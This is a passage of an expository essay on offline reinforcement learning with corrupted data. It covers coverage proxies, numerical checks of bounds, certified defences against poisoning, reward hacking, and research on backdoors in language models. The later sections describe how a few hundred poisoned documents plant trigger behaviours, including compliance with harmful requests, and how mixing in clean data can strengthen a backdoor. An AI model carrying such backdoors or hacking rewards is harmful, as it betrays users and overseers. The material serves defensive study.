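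Steier recommends checking coverage with proxies such as estimated density ratios and *ridge leverage scores*. The leverage score of a state-action pair is $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$, the square of the norm in the pessimistic bonus. In the tabular case with $\lambda = 1$, it is $1/(1 + N(s,a))$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of records of that pair. In the café's log of 1,000 records, the score is 0.0017 for serving from a clean machine and 0.09 for rinsing a clogged one. Steier proposes a "deployment gate" based on such proxies. If coverage is too poor, the developer estimates a range for the policy's return and waits for more data before deploying the policy.

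This gate can fail if someone has forged states and actions. A hundred forged records of rinsing a clogged machine would lower that state-action pair's leverage score from 0.09 to 0.009. Good coverage is also not always enough. In Liu, Snyder and Wei's example with four value functions, the log covers the optimal policy well, yet the learner cannot determine which policy is safe to deploy.

Steier also suggests testing whether linear features are adequate by fitting linear value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether the Bellman errors on held-out records grow with the horizon. A hospital has no data from a random policy and could not ethically collect any.

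The developer must also supply a limit on $\varepsilon$, since without full coverage no algorithm can adapt to an unknown $\varepsilon$. An audit can provide this limit if the records can be checked against an independent source, such as the original laboratory reports. If every record in a random sample proves genuine, the upper limit on $\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of records checked, so 300 records give a limit of 1%.

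### Putting numbers into the bound

Take a problem with 10 steps, 100 features and noiseless rewards between 0 and 1, and suppose that $\kappa = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the corruption term of Zhang and colleagues is

$$\big((\sigma+H)H + H^2\sqrt d\,\big)\sqrt{d\kappa\varepsilon} = (100 + 1{,}000)\sqrt{10} \approx 3{,}480.$$

The return cannot exceed 10, so the bound is vacuous. The term falls below 10 when $\varepsilon$ is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$ and below 1 when $\varepsilon$ is about $8 \times 10^{-10}$, which is less than one forged record in a billion. An audit would need to check about 3.6 billion records to establish the smaller rate. If the comparator is the policy that produced the log, $\kappa$ falls to 1 and the term falls to 1,100, but the bound is still vacuous.

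Even for clean data, Zhang and colleagues' bound is about $416{,}000/\sqrt N$ with the same values. It falls below 10 only after about 1.7 billion records and below 1 after about 170 billion.

| Corruption term | Value at $\varepsilon = 1\%$ | Falls below 1 at |
|---|---|---|
| Partial coverage, $\kappa = 10$ | 3,480 | $8 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Uniform coverage, $\xi = 1/d$ | 1,000 | $10^{-5}$ |
| Lower bound, $dH\varepsilon$ | 10 | $10^{-3}$ |

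The lower bound in the last row comes from environments where the best policy spends about half of its time on a pair that makes up at most 1% of the log, so its $\kappa$ is about 50 or more. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a non-vacuous guarantee when $\kappa$ is smaller.

A variation on the earlier example of the mixed action gives a lower bound for $\kappa$ below 10. The log contains the feature vector $e_2$ in 1% of records and $e_1$ in the rest. At each of ten steps, the learner chooses between an action with features $e_1$, which is worth 0.5, and one with features $0.7\,e_1 + 0.3\,e_2$, which is worth either 0.35 or 0.65. An adversary that controls 1% of the records can hide which of these two values is correct. Over the ten steps, a learner that always picks the same action loses 1.5 in one of the two cases, and one that mixes them equally loses 0.75 in both.

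The second action has $\kappa \approx 9.5$. The best possible guarantee for these values of $H$, $d$, $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ is therefore between 0.75 and 10. Corruption at this level can do real damage, but the figure of 3,480 comes from the proof technique.

### Can a vacuous bound guide design?

Theorists can reply that these bounds are useful because they show which quantities matter and what data to collect, and that nobody should read them as forecasts.

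This defense works for the café. Suppose the owner can pay for 100 more records. If the staff keep their old habits, the sampling part of the bound, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa/N}$, falls by 5%. If they spend those 100 hours rinsing clogged machines, $\kappa$ for the best policy drops from 17 to 1.7, and the sampling part falls by 70%. Rinsing is good advice here because the only decision in doubt is whether to rinse. But calculating $\kappa$ required knowing the best policy, and an owner who did not know it could only try to cover every action.

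The defense is weaker when the guarantees are used to choose an algorithm's settings. With good coverage, the bonus in Zhang and colleagues' theorem was about ten times as large as the linear one in their simulation, so a designer who followed the theorem would make the learner far too cautious. In the control benchmarks, uncertainty weighting scored below robust implicit Q-learning. Uncertainty weighting comes directly from a bound, while researchers identified the main source of robust implicit Q-learning's resilience by experiment.

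An upper bound may grow with some quantity only because of the proof technique. Advice based on that growth is more reliable when a lower bound grows in the same way, as with the dependence on $d$ under uniform coverage. Vacuous bounds can thus help practitioners decide which records to collect next, but not how large to make a penalty or how many forgeries to tolerate in a log.

### Evaluating the policy itself

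*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a given policy's return from data collected by other policies. It can give a much tighter estimate than a general theorem because it uses the logged data.

In the café, all ten records of rinsing a clogged machine show a clean machine afterwards. If rinsing worked less than 74% of the time, ten successes in a row would have a probability below 5%. With 95% confidence, rinsing in the second hour is therefore worth at least $0.74 \times 1 + 0.26 \times 0.2 = 0.79$, while serving is worth 0.4. Ten records are enough to show at this confidence level that rinsing is better, whereas the general formula for the pessimistic bonus required almost half a million records in total.

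The conclusion holds despite some forgery. If an adversary turned as many as four failures into successes, at least six of the ten trials were genuine successes. The success rate is then at least 30%, and rinsing is worth at least 0.44. With five forgeries, or 0.5% of the log, the guaranteed value drops to 0.38, and the log is no longer enough to conclude that rinsing is better.

This calculation is easy because only one decision is in doubt and its consequences last one hour. Over long horizons, importance weights can become very large, and methods that estimate value functions need assumptions about coverage and function classes. Choosing the best of many policies by their estimates on a single log favors policies whose estimates are too high by chance, so the final estimate should use separate records. Those records must be trustworthy, because evaluation on a falsified log tends to support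 the policy learned from it.

### Certificates against poisoning

Deliberately corrupting training data is called *poisoning*. A *certificate* is a limit on its effect that a program computes for a particular log and training run. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, presented the first such certificates for offline reinforcement learning. Their method works with neural networks and doesn't assume a linear MDP:

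1. Split the episodes into groups, for example 50, by a fixed rule that depends only on each episode's own content.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. In each state, take the action that gets the most votes from these policies.

Adding or removing an episode affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. Replacing an episode counts as two changes. Suppose 42 policies vote for braking and 8 for accelerating. After 16 changes to the log, braking would still win by at least 26 to 24, so the decision is certified against 16 changes.

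With 50 groups, the average decision tolerated about 17 changes in the video game Freeway and about 2 in the video game Breakout. The tolerance cannot exceed half the number of groups, in this case 25, which is 0.02% of the 121,892 episodes in the Freeway dataset and 0.01% of the 209,049 in the Breakout dataset. More groups raise this limit but leave less data for each policy.

Wu and colleagues also compute a lower limit on the total reward of an episode by tracing every sequence of actions that poisoning could cause. The number of sequences grows so quickly that they shortened the episodes to 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. The method also requires a deterministic environment.

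Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remove these restrictions with *differential privacy*. This technique adds random noise during training so that no few records have much influence on the result. Changing a given number of records can then multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most $e^\omega$, apart from a small extra probability $\delta$. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, the policy $\tilde\pi$ from a poisoned log and the policy $\pi$ from the clean log satisfy

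$$J(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; e^{-\omega}\big(J(\pi) - b\,\delta\big),$$

where $J$ is the expected return, averaged over the randomness in training as well. For $\omega = 0.69$ and negligible $\delta$, the poisoned policy keeps at least half of the clean policy's return. Both $\omega$ and the protection it provides depend on the noise and on how many records the adversary can change.

More noise improves the certificate but reduces the return on clean data. The table gives results for one learning algorithm, a deep Q-network, including the number of changed episodes that the average decision tolerates.

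| Method | Freeway, return | Freeway, tolerated | Breakout, return | Breakout, tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20.1 | none certified | 385.4 | none certified |
| Least noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Most noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |

For the return as a whole, the certificate guarantees a loss of less than half when up to 7.17% of the Freeway episodes are poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Comparing these percentages exaggerates the improvement, because COPA's must refer to a larger dataset. The new dataset has only 976 episodes, so 7.17% of it is 70 episodes, and 0.008% would be less than one. If COPA's figure refers to the original 121,892 episodes, it is about ten episodes, and the new certificate tolerates about seven times as many poisoned episodes, not 900 times as many. For Breakout, the new figure is 2.05%,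 or about 75 of 3,648 episodes.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues estimate $J(\pi)$ by training 50 policies and playing 500 episodes in the real game. At their confidence level, the uncertainty from 500 episodes is about 9% of the largest possible return. A hospital cannot run such a test before deployment, but it could still use the certificates for individual decisions, because those certificates require no trial episodes.

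A certificate also uses a different comparator from the bounds. It limits the difference between the policy learned from the clean log and the one learned from the poisoned log, but both may be poor. A program that ignored the café's log and always served would get a perfect certificate and still lose 0.3 per shift.

### What a valid bound promises

Suppose a bound on the gap is 0.5, its assumptions hold, and the comparator is current practice, which earns 7 out of a possible 10. The learned policy then has an expected return of at least 6.5, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the log. Over 10,000 independent episodes, its average return will be at least 6.37 with 95% confidence.

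The guarantee is strong in several respects. It requires no trial of the policy and holds for every adversary within the budget, whatever the adversary's aim. It covers the combined effect of all the policy's mistakes, including those that lead to unfamiliar states. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a pessimistic learner with enough clean data eventually matches the best policy that has a finite $\kappa$, even if nobody knows which policy that is.

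### A disaster in one of 100,000 episodes

Suppose a policy earns 10 points in ordinary episodes but fails completely and earns 0 in one episode out of 100,000. Its average return is 9.9999, which is 0.0001 below that of a perfect policy. If it runs for a million episodes a year, it will fail completely about ten times.

A bound of 0.5 on that gap would allow complete failure in 5% of episodes. To rule out the failure rate of one in 100,000, the bound would have to fall below 0.0001. If the bound shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt N$, this takes 25 million times as many records.

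Making the reward for a disaster hugely negative does not solve the problem. With a reward of −1,000,000, the same disasters lower the average return by 10, which is easy to notice. But the range of returns is now about 100,000 times as wide, so the bound of 0.5 grows to 50,000.

Testing a policy also takes many episodes. It must complete about 300,000 without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that disasters occur less than once in 100,000. Certificates for single decisions address part of the problem, and Wu and colleagues give braking for pedestrians as an example of a decision worth certifying. But they also argue that votes tend to be closer at such critical moments, which makes the certificate weakest there.

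### A poor comparator or a wrong reward

If the best policy that a log covers earns 3 out of 10, a gap of 0.1 to that policy guarantees a return of only 2.9. A log may cover no better policy when everyone who contributed to it made the same mistake.

All the guarantees also refer to the reward that the developer specified, or to one inferred from human preferences under a model of how people choose. Let $\hat r$ be the specified reward and $r$ the one that people actually care about. The gap in terms of $r$ is at most

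$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_{\hat r}(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi) \;+\; H\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\tilde\pi}}|\hat r - r| \;+\; H\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}|\hat r - r| .$$

The last term is the dangerous one because the learned policy favors actions with high $\hat r$, including those for which $\hat r$ is too high.

Suppose the café's specified reward is based on the orders rung up on the till. In one of the 1,000 logged hours, a barista rang up every order without making any coffee, so the till recorded a reward of 1 when the true reward was 0. The two rewards agree in every other hour, so their average difference over the log is only 0.001. Yet a policy of ringing up orders without making coffee earns 3 per shift according to the till and 0 in reality. Its gap to the café's best policy is −0.7 under the specified reward and 2.3 under the true one.

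In a log of 1,000 records, pessimism would prevent this, because the trick appears only once and so carries a large penalty. In a log of a million, the trick earns a high reward in about 1,000 records, so the penalty is small and the learner adopts the trick. More data makes the outcome worse here because pessimism protects only against a lack of evidence.

Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. A specified reward is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, but the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the reference policy. The café example fits this definition, with a correlation above 0.99 over the log.

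*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that maximizing a reward model can lead to reward hacking if the model rates even one bad output above the best one. Smaller errors can also do harm. If a language model often gives a bad answer and the reward model rates that answer as mediocre, training can stall near it, even though the best answer has a higher rating.

For language models, the reward model's accuracy also changes as the policy is trained. The reward model is fitted to answers from the initial model, but the policy's answers move away from these during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the estimated reward parameters then become inconsistent for the new policy, so more labeled answers from the initial model would not correct them. Refitting the reward model at intervals, with more weight on answers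 the new policy is likely to give, improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. This corrects for the shift in answers but not for labels that favor the wrong answers.

The label "hackable" does not indicate how bad the result will be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the policy may still be beneficial, or it may be harmful or catastrophic. Telling these cases apart requires a reference value for the true return, and a gap in the specified reward does not supply one.

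### Inputs with a rare trigger

The suboptimality gap is an average over episodes in the clean environment. If a phrase appears in a fraction $q$ of those episodes, the policy's behavior after the phrase can change the gap by at most $qH$, which is zero if the phrase never appears. But once the policy is deployed, someone who knows the phrase can enter it at will.

A *backdoor* is unwanted behavior that appears only after such a trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much poisoned data it takes to create one. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave larger models more text, as is usual, but fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500 regardless of model size. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger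 phrase.

At every size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. The models still wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the contaminated fraction fell by a factor of more than 20 with little change in the effect.

In *fine-tuning*, a later and much smaller stage of training, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

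The share of poisoned documents can matter so little for the same reason that ten forged records were enough to mislead the café's learner about rinsing. If a trigger phrase appears only in poisoned documents, those documents are the model's only evidence about what should follow it, however much other text there is. The contamination fraction is therefore 100% among texts with the trigger, even though it is tiny overall.

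Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviors that are easy to measure. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors. They did not test whether backdoors created in the first stage survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards.

### When clean data strengthens the effect

Diluting poisoned data with clean data can increase harm, even though it lowers the contamination fraction $\varepsilon$. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report cases of this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 poisoned examples that all contained the name Michael. The examples came from a source that answered in German, but contained no German themselves, and the resulting model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 similar clean examples without that name, which reduced $\varepsilon$ from 100% to under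 5%, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Longer training did not explain the change, because training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture used still produced no German. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the examples poisoned and was absent when none or all of them were.

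Similar results appeared in other settings. The table shows how often the unwanted behavior occurred when the trigger was present.

| Unwanted behavior | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading certain handwritten digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

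Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the learner can attribute the trait to either, and it favors the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that appears after the trigger is

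$$\frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $q$ now measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, and $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists change. With their illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ and with $q = 1$, the share rises from 3% to 76% when 100,000 clean examples join 5,000 poisoned ones. For a fixed total of 30,000, the formula has its peak when half of the data is poisoned, so it reproduces the shape of the experimental curve but not the exact position of its peak. It also does not explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without clean data.

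The clean data had to provide a contrast. In the German experiment, replacing the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the effect, as did removing the names from all examples. The experiments used small models, and most trained only a small set of added weights, so the results may not carry over to fully training large models. Other studies that Clarke and colleagues review found that clean data weakened poisoning or made no difference.

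These findings do not contradict the theorems. A bound for contamination fraction $\varepsilon$ covers every attack that alters at most that share of the data, so the bound for full contamination also covers an attack that alters only 30%, and the bound cannot decrease as $\varepsilon$ grows. But this does not imply that a particular set of poisoned examples becomes less harmful as their share of the data falls. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone may therefore find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing it with clean data.
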